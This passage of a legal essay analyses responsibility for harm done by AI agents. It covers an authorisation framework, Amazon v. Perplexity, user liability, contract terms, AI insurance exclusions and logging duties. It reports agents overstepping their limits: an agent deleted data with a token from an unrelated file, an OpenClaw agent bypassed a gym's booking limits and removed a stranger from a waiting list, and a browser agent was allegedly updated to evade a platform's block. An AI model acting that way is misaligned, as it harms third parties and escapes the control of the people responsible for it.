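- **Meaning (σ):** it is what the person asked for.
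- **Evidence (ε):** it relies on permitted, up-to-date information.
- **Method (π):** it uses an approved procedure and approved tools.
- **Authority (ι):** the agent's role allows it.

In symbols, where A is the set of available actions:

**D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}**

The symbol ∧ means "and", so failing one check is enough to exclude an action. Because software often can't be certain that a check holds, Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities:

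**Pr(all four checks hold) ≥ α(R(a))**

Here R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises.

One of their examples is an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Suppose the company requires 90% confidence to place a refundable hold on a seat and 99% to buy a ticket. The agent finds a flight costing 150 more and is 98% sure of each of the four checks. If the checks are independent, its overall confidence is 0.98⁴ ≈ 92%, so it may hold the seat but must ask before buying. To buy without asking, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each check. A flight costing 260 more fails the authority check however confident the agent is.

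Actions that are acceptable one at a time can be unacceptable together. Three changes of 150 are each under the cap, but together they add 450 to the trip. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a check on the whole sequence of actions, which can cover cumulative risk and rules such as not letting the same person both draft and approve a payment.

The PocketOS deletion would have failed at least the authority and method checks, since nobody had asked for it and the token came from an unrelated file. Railway's API checked only the token, but Railway couldn't have run all four checks because it didn't know the agent's task. A tool provider can enforce limits on operations, objects and amounts, but the deployer and integrator have to supply the purpose.

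The proposal's weak point is its probabilities, because if the model estimates them itself, it will pass its own test even when it is confidently mistaken. The proposal is purely conceptual and reports no new data, and Armesto and Kolb are both executives at a company that develops related products. They acknowledge that an action can be authorised under a bad policy and still be wrong.

### When a platform refuses the agent

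At PocketOS, a credential allowed a deletion that nobody had authorised. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, users authorised an agent to shop for them, but Amazon objected. The agent is the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and it can browse and buy things through a user's own Amazon account.

Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon's lawyer then sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop, accusing it of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and its California counterpart. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined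 its advertising (Jones Day, 2026, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found the users' permission irrelevant because Amazon had not authorised the access. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's holding that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon.

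The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, but a software industry group complained that the decision made it very uncertain when an operator is responsible for what its agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). On 10 September, the court refused to reconsider (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

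Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Such details could matter because the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, reads the August decision as encouraging courts to examine exactly what an agent's supplier does for its users. A supplier that does enough could be treated in law as the party accessing the site. When Amazon filed the amended complaint, the case was back in the lower court and the main questions were undecided.

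Amazon has a stronger case for making agents identify themselves than for keeping them out. It has a commercial reason to exclude agents, because it earns money from showing people its own pages. But a platform that can recognise an agent can also give it narrower permissions, for instance by letting it fill a basket and leaving payment to the customer. If an agent disguised as a person orders the wrong thing, the platform can fairly reply that it had no chance to apply those limits.

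The August decision may also leave users more exposed, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon can hold the user to its terms. The court noted that its ruling doesn't prevent this. In September, Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. People who had sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as Amazon customers.

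## Users: instructions, supervision and misuse

The Ninth Circuit held that the user of a shopping agent is the one who accesses Amazon, but it did not decide how far users must answer for everything their agents do. That depends mostly on what the user asked for and could have checked. A clerk at the letting agency might do any of these:

- **Ask for the harm:** she tells the assistant to close the tenancy of somebody she dislikes.
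- **Set a goal and leave the means open:** she tells it to "free up ten flats by September".
- **Give a proper instruction that the system disregards:** she asks for a list of tenants who are leaving, and the assistant closes their tenancies.
- **Fail to check:** she approves forty closures without reading them.

It also matters who the user is. An employee works for an organisation that chose the system and can usually pay for the damage. Professionals such as solicitors sell their judgment, so clients can expect them to use it whatever software they have. A private person has no employer to share the responsibility. Under fault-based law such as England's, the usual positions are roughly these:

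| | Employee | Professional | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the harm | Liable, and often the employer too | Liable, and may lose the right to practise | Liable |
| Leaves the means open | The employer answers for a careless instruction | Liable if a competent colleague would have set limits | Liable if careless, but seldom guilty of a crime |
| System disregards a proper instruction | Seldom at fault | Seldom at fault, unless the tool was a poor choice | Seldom at fault, but may have to honour a contract |
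| Fails to check | The employer answers, especially if it left no time for checking | Usually liable, because checking is part of the job | Depends on whether checking was practical |

### Asking for the harm

A user who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is guilty in the same way as a burglar who uses a crowbar. Criminal law needs a special rule only when the criminal gets another person to carry out the crime.

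*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) retells an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she didn't know about the poison. She was an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out the physical act of a crime without the guilty mind it requires. The law treats whoever used the innocent agent as having committed the crime personally.

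Software isn't a person, so the question of its innocence doesn't arise. The rule about committing a crime through innocent people matters when an AI agent hires people, which it can already do through a website called RentAHuman. Suppose a user tells an agent to organise a bank robbery, and it pays one stranger to rent a van and another to drive it to a particular street. If the strangers know nothing about the robbery, they are innocent and the user is guilty. A driver who suspected something and chose not to ask could also be guilty, because a court may treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

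The developer may still have to explain its own role. If the user got around the model's safeguards by deception, the developer can point to those safeguards and to a usage policy that prohibited the request. Its defense is weaker if the model complied with a direct request.

The innocent-agent rule doesn't apply when the user has no guilty mind either. In another of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with hired staff and weekly meetings. Krook concludes that the user is not criminally liable because the user never intended a crime. That seems right until the user discovers the scheme. A user who then keeps it running has made a new choice, knowing what it involves.

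### A place in a full class

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a much less serious case. A man it called Andrew was using an agent that ran Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. According to AUSCERT (2026), a cyber security organisation, he asked the agent to book a gym class, and it got around the booking limits and reserved places weeks earlier than the system was meant to allow.

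Later, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the first person's place on the list, apparently to test whether it could, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

Some reports say the other person lost a place in the class, but the Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), says it was a place on the waiting list. The later accounts rely on ABC's story, so the details depend largely on what Andrew told ABC.

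PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that private users can now set up their own agents. Andrew therefore made some of the choices that an integrator or deployer would make for an office worker, such as what the agent could access and whether it had to ask before acting.

Hardly anyone would expect a request for a gym class to lead to hacking. Andrew's request about the waiting list is harder to excuse. If he had noticed that the earlier bookings broke the gym's limit, he knew that his agent would bypass rules. He also works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, so he probably knew more about agents than most gym-goers. And there are very few honest ways to move up a waiting list, apart from asking the gym for a favour. In his defence, he asked whether moving up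 was possible, and a human assistant would have answered before removing anybody.

A criminal case would be difficult. Australia's federal code has a section on "commission by proxy" (Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2024)), but a prosecutor would still have to prove whatever state of mind the offence requires. For comparison, the basic hacking offence in England's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend to access a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. Nothing in the reports shows that Andrew intended to cancel a stranger's place, and his attempt to reverse it suggests that he didn't. Repeating the request after learning what the agent had done would suggest that he did.

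A civil claim is hardly worth bringing, because a place on a gym's waiting list is worth almost nothing. Andrew owes the other person an explanation and an apology. If the list had been for surgery, the same open question could have led to serious harm, and a court would look closely at why he let the agent act without approval.

TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists OpenClaw's developers, the company behind the model, and the gym as the other candidates for blame. The maker of the booking software belongs on that list, probably at the top. Its system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it, so any customer with some technical skill could have cancelled someone else's reservation without AI.

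ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and to review and approve their actions, particularly when other people may be affected. Reviewing and approving the agent's actions would have helped Andrew, but limiting it to low-risk tasks would not have, because booking a gym class sounds very low-risk. Anyone who makes a similar request next year will find it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

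### Dice and vague goals

People often set a goal without saying how to reach it because they don't know how to do the job themselves. But a vague goal can also let them get something dishonest done without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

Each participant saw ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on. An honest person would make about 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would make 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it:

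| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

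In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. They probably understood what the machine would do, at least with the training data, because a separate group mostly predicted its behaviour correctly. It is therefore fair to ask why a user chose a vague goal, as with any other arrangement, and why somebody built the dial. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

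The 15% figure doesn't apply directly to today's agents, because people usually instruct them in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the dice task, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a similar experiment on tax, the difference was small, with people wanting machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%.

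The agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while four AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

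The dice task also had no honest way to earn more, so participants who asked for profit were asking the agent to lie. "Free up ten flats" is different, because the agency could offer tenants money to leave early. Andrew's request about the waiting list is closer to the dice task. But the participants who cheated got what they had asked for, and the experiments didn't measure how often an agent does something its user never wanted, so they can't show whether that happened at the gym.

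### When the system disregards the instruction

A user who gave a clear and sensible instruction has usually not been careless, unless the system had already ignored similar instructions. The fault is more likely to lie with the companies that built the system. Users are more likely to be held responsible for contracts the agent makes, because the other party can't see what the user told the agent.

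Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to order 20 chairs, and it orders 200. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), would deal with the order in this way:

1. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, they follow it.
2. Otherwise, the order belongs to whoever used the system for that purpose. Control over the system and benefit from the order both count, so this would normally be the manager's company.
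3. The company can't deny that the order was its own merely because the result was unexpected.

An optional article then lets the company out of the order only if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

If 200 chairs is an ordinary order for the seller, the company is bound by it. If the agent orders 20,000 chairs and the seller knows that the company has thirty staff, the seller can't rely on the order. But if the agent had already multiplied two earlier orders by ten and the company kept using it, the company could reasonably have expected a third mistake. It would then fail the first condition even if the seller had noticed that something was wrong, though the ordinary law on contractual mistakes might still help it.

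This seems a fair way to divide the risk between the company and the seller, since only the company chose the agent. It doesn't settle who was at fault, and the company can still claim against the agent's supplier. The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024, but it has force only in countries that enact it, and they can leave out the optional article.

The Model Law also prevents people from excusing a breach of contract solely because an automated system committed it. If the gym's terms prohibited booking so far ahead, Andrew couldn't defend himself by blaming the agent under a law that adopted this rule. The rule wouldn't help the person he displaced, because the two of them had no contract.

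### Failing to check

Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI system's suggestions may eventually approve them without thinking. They hold regulated firms responsible for countering this through training and procedures. That is the right starting point for employees, because they rarely decide how much time they get. By the earlier figures, the clerk needs half an hour to check a month's closures. If the agency set aside that half hour and she spent it on something else, she was careless, but the agency would still normally have to pay for the resulting harm.

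Professionals have less excuse for failing to check an AI system's output. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They could have looked up the cases in minutes, and a lawyer's signature on a brief is supposed to mean that someone has checked its citations.

A private person can supervise an agent effectively only if it reports back before taking a step that nobody can reverse. Andrew read his agent's report, but by then the agent had removed the other person and couldn't undo it.

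### Whether users carry too much

Users are easy to identify, and their prompts start the process, so they can end up as the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over, like the Uber safety driver whose case *Operational Agency* (2026) cites. In 2025, a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the fault for a fatal Tesla crash to the driver.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a button. If it builds the usual car, the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. But suppose a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car instead of stopping. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold that person entirely responsible for the result, which they could neither foresee nor control.

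This is a good objection to blaming users just because nothing would have happened without them. It is weaker if the user knew that the robots improvise, but users often don't know this in enough detail. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may accept risks its user would never take, and that the difference is hard to detect or correct.

Krook would fill the gap in criminal law partly by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That goes too far for private users. Andrew could be convicted of a crime over a gym class even if he meant only to jump a queue, and what counts as common knowledge about agents changes every few months. Krook's other proposal, an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, is much easier to defend because it depends on what the user meant to do.

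Shifting all responsibility away from users creates problems. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that courts will hold developers strictly liable under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful, so victims would have to prove carelessness. Users who never had to answer for vague goals would also have a reason to keep them vague, as most people with the profit dial did.

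We can reasonably expect users to set limits, withhold access the agent doesn't need, and stop using it when it does something alarming. Andrew could have required his agent to ask before it cancelled anything, but that would have protected the other gym-goers only from his agent. A proper check in the booking software would have protected them from every user's agent.

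## Contracts that shift responsibility between the parties

The terms people accept to use an agent often require more of them than a court would. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and require users to set limits and review the agents' actions. If Andrew had been using an OpenAI agent, he would have agreed to these terms before it did anything with the gym's waiting list.

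Such a term sets in advance how Andrew and OpenAI divide the risk. It doesn't determine whether Andrew was careless, and it doesn't affect the person he displaced. Companies make similar agreements throughout the supply chain.

### Usage policies

A model developer has no direct relationship with most of the people who use its model through other companies' products, so it makes its customers responsible for them. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business can build products on Claude only if it and its users follow Anthropic's usage policy. The business must also judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose, decide where a person should review them, and warn its users to check factual claims. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything people do through the customer's application.

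An integrator can keep these promises only if its own contracts contain matching terms. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, calls this "flowing down" obligations and recommends that the integrator also filter content, monitor use and keep logs.

Parties pass duties down the supply chain more easily than they pass down information. The letting agency may have promised to review the assistant's work where appropriate, but nobody told it that the assistant misread "giving notice".

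### Warranties and disclaimers

A warranty is a promise about what a supplier provides, and the customer can claim compensation if the promise is false. A disclaimer excludes such promises. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and expressly refuses to promise that they are accurate. But OpenAI warrants in its agreement that its services will match their documentation in all material respects.

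A warranty that the model will work as documented protects the integrator less than it seems to. If the documentation states that the model often acts without asking, a model that closes a tenancy without asking doesn't breach the warranty. The disclosure still helps the integrator, because it can add a confirmation step, but the integrator bears the risk if it doesn't add one.

### Caps on liability

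Anthropic and OpenAI both limit most of their liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence, and its terms exclude indirect losses, lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Some caps are much lower, such as the $1,000 limit that OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* set on its liability to shops that supply it with product data.

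Developers have a decent argument for liability caps. A customer paying £200 a month might use the model to write birthday cards or to run a warehouse, and the developer can't price the warehouse risk into a subscription. But a cap tied to fees weakens the developer's financial reason to prevent expensive accidents, since a £1 million loss to the customer costs the developer no more than a £3,000 loss.

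In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from limiting its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires any cap on its liability for other losses from negligence to be reasonable. The agency could use the Act against the integrator, but the integrator would find it harder to use against Anthropic, because Anthropic's terms put British customers under Irish law and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin.

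### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, often including the cost of defending a claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property. Customers promise more in return. The table combines the two developers' terms with clauses quoted by Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, a study of the terms of AI coding tools:

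| Supplier | What the customer has to cover |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (business terms) | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy and certain other rules |
| OpenAI (business terms, May 2025) | Claims related to the customer's application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Cursor | Claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of others' rights, or content the user submits |
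| Replit | Any loss Replit suffers as a result of the customer's use of its platform |

If a car rental firm had sued Cursor over the bookings that PocketOS lost, Cursor might have struggled to show that its clause covered the claim, because PocketOS hadn't obviously done any of the things the clause lists. Replit's wording would easily have covered such a claim.

Now suppose the tenant sues the model developer. Under OpenAI's wording, her claim relates to the integrator's application, so the integrator might have to pay the developer's damages and legal fees. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but the tenant's email was an input, so Anthropic could try to rely on its indemnity clause too. The twelve-month caps don't apply to indemnities, so the integrator's liability would be unlimited. The integrator could reply that the developer was negligent, and English courts are reluctant to read an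 indemnity as covering the protected party's own negligence unless the wording is clear.

The developers' own indemnities have large exceptions. Anthropic's doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining Claude with other companies' technology, which is an integrator's job. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs has a similar exception, and another for customers who ignored or switched off its safety features.

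It makes sense for developers to cover copyright claims about training data, because only they chose the data. But only they chose how to train the model's behaviour, and neither developer's standard terms include an indemnity for harm from that behaviour.

### How common these terms are

Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online software generally, using data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts:

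| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack doesn't state how many AI contracts the comparison covers, so the small differences may mean nothing. Liability caps look like ordinary software practice. The larger differences are in what vendors promise about the product, where AI vendors promise much less than other software vendors. Only 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

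Consumers get even less protection. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the 21 documents that made up the terms of six chatbots in November 2025. Two people annotated each chatbot's terms using a list of 59 questions. All six made users liable for the chatbot's outputs, none made the provider liable, and none explained how users could control the outputs. Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable because the provider's model and hidden instructions also shape every answer.

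Treude found the same general pattern in 14 documents covering nine coding tools. Under these terms, whatever an agent does counts as the customer's own use of the product, regardless of how autonomously the agent acted. The two studies overlap in covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but these companies' terms are among those that affect the most people.

### The squeezed middle

A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) describes companies that build on someone else's model as the "squeezed middle". Their customers demand strong promises from them, but their suppliers won't make equivalent ones.

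Suppose the integrator pays the developer £40,000 a year and sells its assistant to letting agencies for £5,000 a year each. The developer replaces the model, and the assistant wrongly closes 150 tenancies, five at each of 30 agencies, before anyone notices. Each mistake costs £3,000, or £450,000 in total. The agencies compensate the tenants and claim the money back from the integrator.

| The integrator's promise to each agency | Developer pays at most | Integrator bears at least | Agencies bear |
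|---|---|---|---|
| To cover the whole loss | £40,000 | £410,000 | £0 |
| To cover up to one year's fees | £40,000 | £110,000 | £300,000 |

The developer would probably pay less than £40,000. It sold the model "as is", so it may not have broken any promise, and it could argue that what the integrator owes its customers is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes.

The integrator's best protection is a cap of its own, but this moves £300,000 of the loss to the agencies, which had even less control over the model. A large agency may also refuse to sign. The integrator could also ask the developer for notice before it replaces the model, which would cost the developer far less than a higher cap and might prevent the accident. Even a well-negotiated contract between two parties doesn't settle the responsibility of the others. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) notes that an agreement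 between a user and an agent's provider doesn't settle responsibility among that provider, the model provider, the tool provider and the platform.

### What a contract can't do

A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. The tenant never accepted the integrator's cap, so the cap can't reduce her claim if she sues the integrator in negligence. An indemnity doesn't affect her claim either, since it only determines who reimburses whom once she has been paid. Better technology wouldn't change this. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes commitments that AI agents can't break, accepts that protecting outsiders requires additional institutions.

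The revised Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their strict liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The directive lets a product's manufacturer agree not to reclaim money from a small software supplier whose component was defective.

Regulatory duties also mostly stay with the party the law assigns them to. An employer that uses a high-risk recruitment system can pay the vendor to help with oversight, but the employer still has the deployer's duties. Article 25(4) requires written agreements under which suppliers help the provider, but the provider keeps its duties. The narrow exception is Article 25(1)(a), which lets a contract allocate the duties differently when a high-risk system is rebranded.

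Contracts can still keep information from regulators. Pandit and colleagues found that the French developer Mistral prohibited customers from reporting serious incidents to an authority unless AI law required it. The clause would stop a customer from voluntarily warning the authority.

### Borrowing from data protection law

Under Article 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. They must make an "arrangement" that sets out who does what, including who answers people's requests about their data. The arrangement must reflect their real roles, and they must make its essence available to the people whose data they use.

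Those people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the arrangement provides. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for the same damage owes the injured person full compensation and can then seek a share from the others.

In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German training company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to its Facebook page, although the company received only anonymous statistics. The court added that joint responsibility doesn't have to be equal. Facebook then wrote the required arrangement itself and published it as the standard for everyone who ran a page. German regulators considered it inadequate, and a small business that disagreed with it could hardly negotiate.

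Article 26 rarely applies between a business and its AI vendor, because the vendor usually handles personal data on the business's instructions. But the parties to an AI contract could use the same idea. The integrator, the agency and the records company could each sign a one-page list of who tests cancellations, who checks that the confirmation box covers requests from software, and who warns the others when the model changes. If they had written down the second item, they would probably have noticed the gap that led to the tenant losing her flat. They could also publish a short version with one address for complaints.

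Companies could even use their contracts to copy an outsider's right to claim against each of them. Since 1999, English law has allowed a contract to give someone outside it a right to enforce it, but commercial contracts routinely exclude that right. Few suppliers will voluntarily let more people claim against them, so this would probably need legislation.

### When insurers exclude AI

Liability insurance helps the integrator caught in the middle, which can survive owing £410,000 if its insurer pays most of it. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered AI losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" cover with insurers' earlier cover for hacking losses, which they hadn't priced. Insurers eventually excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

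Their concern about AI is reasonable. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, so what might have been one bad unit becomes thousands of identical claims. The 150 closed tenancies likewise all follow from one model update.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for product liability cover, removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" any model trained on data that can create "content or responses". The broadest of the three forms also removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which in the standard American policy includes wrongful eviction by or on behalf of a landlord. If the letting agency were in Sacramento, that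 exclusion could therefore remove its cover for the tenant's claim.

An insurance exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI may apply whenever AI is one of the causes, whereas tracing also considers what each party arranged. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay even if the main fault was a missing confirmation box in ordinary software. Nobody knows yet how broadly courts will let insurers apply these exclusions, because there was no leading case by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

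The integrator would look first to its errors and omissions policy, which can cover liability for faulty software, according to the law firm Fenwick. But the insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies too.

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use the standard generative AI exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. This figure is not a count of policies, and in July an executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some British insurers instead writing AI cover expressly into their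 policies.

The same executive argued that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. Some insurers may instead charge extra for AI cover, which would be better for victims and could reward integrators that test their products. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, that replaced the lost cover. The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns builders that an exclusion can also put a business in breach of its other contracts. An agency that requires its suppliers to carry liability insurance should therefore ask whether the policy covers AI.

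If it doesn't, the integrator's promise to cover the whole loss may be worthless, because a £410,000 bill could bankrupt the integrator and leave the agencies to bear most of the loss. The developer could probably afford to pay, but its contract with the integrator caps the integrator's claim at £40,000. Tenants who hadn't already been compensated could sue the developer without any cap, but in England they would have to prove that it was careless.

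## Records that show who arranged what

A tenant who sues a model developer for carelessness needs evidence that she can't collect herself. The developer has the test results, the integrator has the instructions it gave the model, and the records company knows which logins could close a tenancy. Anyone tracing responsibility needs the same evidence:

| Tracing question | Records that help to answer it | Who usually has them |
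|---|---|---|
| What did the party set up? | Model and version, fine-tuning data, system prompt, permissions in force that day | Each company, for its own part |
| What did it know and control? | Test results, alerts, complaints, lists of who could change which setting | Each company, for its own part |
| What did its role require? | Contracts, instructions for use, warnings from suppliers | Both sides of each contract |
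| Was this harm among the risks the duty covers? | Risk assessments, the reasons for each safeguard | Mostly the integrator and the tool provider |
| Did a later party's free choice displace it? | The user's instruction, tool calls, human approvals and what the approver saw | Integrator, deployer and tool provider |

The records have to describe the system as it was when the harm occurred. Railway changed its deletion rules within days of the PocketOS accident, so anyone who checked them in May would have found a 48-hour delay that did not exist on 24 April.

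Automatic logs also miss most omissions. No software recorded that the integrator failed to test a cancellation. Proof would have to come from a test plan that omits the test, or from an email in which somebody decided there wasn't time for it.

### One missing line

A good log of the cancelled tenancy might look like this:

| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Clerk 4 instructs: close the tenancies of everyone who has given notice this month |
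| 2 | 09:14:03 | Assistant starts: model 5.1, fine-tune 12, system prompt 31 |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Assistant reads email from tenant of flat 17, labels it "leaving" |
| 4 | 09:14:11 | Assistant sends "close tenancy, flat 17" with a clerk-level login |
| 5 | 09:14:11 | Records software: no confirmation requested |
| 6 | 09:14:12 | Records software: tenancy closed |

Without line 5, the log fits three accounts of what happened, and each company could pick the one that suited it. The records software may never have prompted for confirmation, in which case the records company and the integrator would have to explain why. It may have prompted and the assistant answered yes by itself, which the integrator and possibly the developer would have to explain. Or the clerk may have clicked yes, in which case the agency would have to explain how much time she had to check.

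Line 5 is also the line that a programmer is most likely to leave out, because it records something that did not happen.

If line 2 were lost, nobody could rerun the tenant's email through the same version to see whether the mistake came from the fine-tuning, the system prompt or the original model.

### Logging under the AI Act

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

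appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data logs should contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for those systems must include when each use began and ended, the database checked, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For recruitment software, a provider could argue that Article 12 doesn't require logs to name whoever approved a rejection.

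Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Security vendor FireTail's guide *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) argues that notes written by a person reviewing outputs do not satisfy Article 12, because the system must generate the log itself as events occur.

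These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028, and would never apply to the letting assistant. They appear not to cover a developer that only hosts the model inside someone else's high-risk system, since it isn't the system's provider. The developer's records would be very important if the fault lay in the model, so the integrator should secure access to them by contract.

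### Disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses victims' access to records. Courts in England and Ireland have long ordered parties to hand over documents, but Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* notes that many EU countries have had very limited rules on this. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that a correction published in May 2026 moved by a day.

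The tenant's hotel bill is outside the directive, but it does cover the destruction of private data. Suppose a woman in Lyon buys an AI assistant to tidy her files, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. Her claim could go like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as screenshots of the folder before and after.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require an understandable format, so the manufacturer can't simply send her two million lines of code and logs.
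3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the loss if the loss is of a kind typical of that defect.

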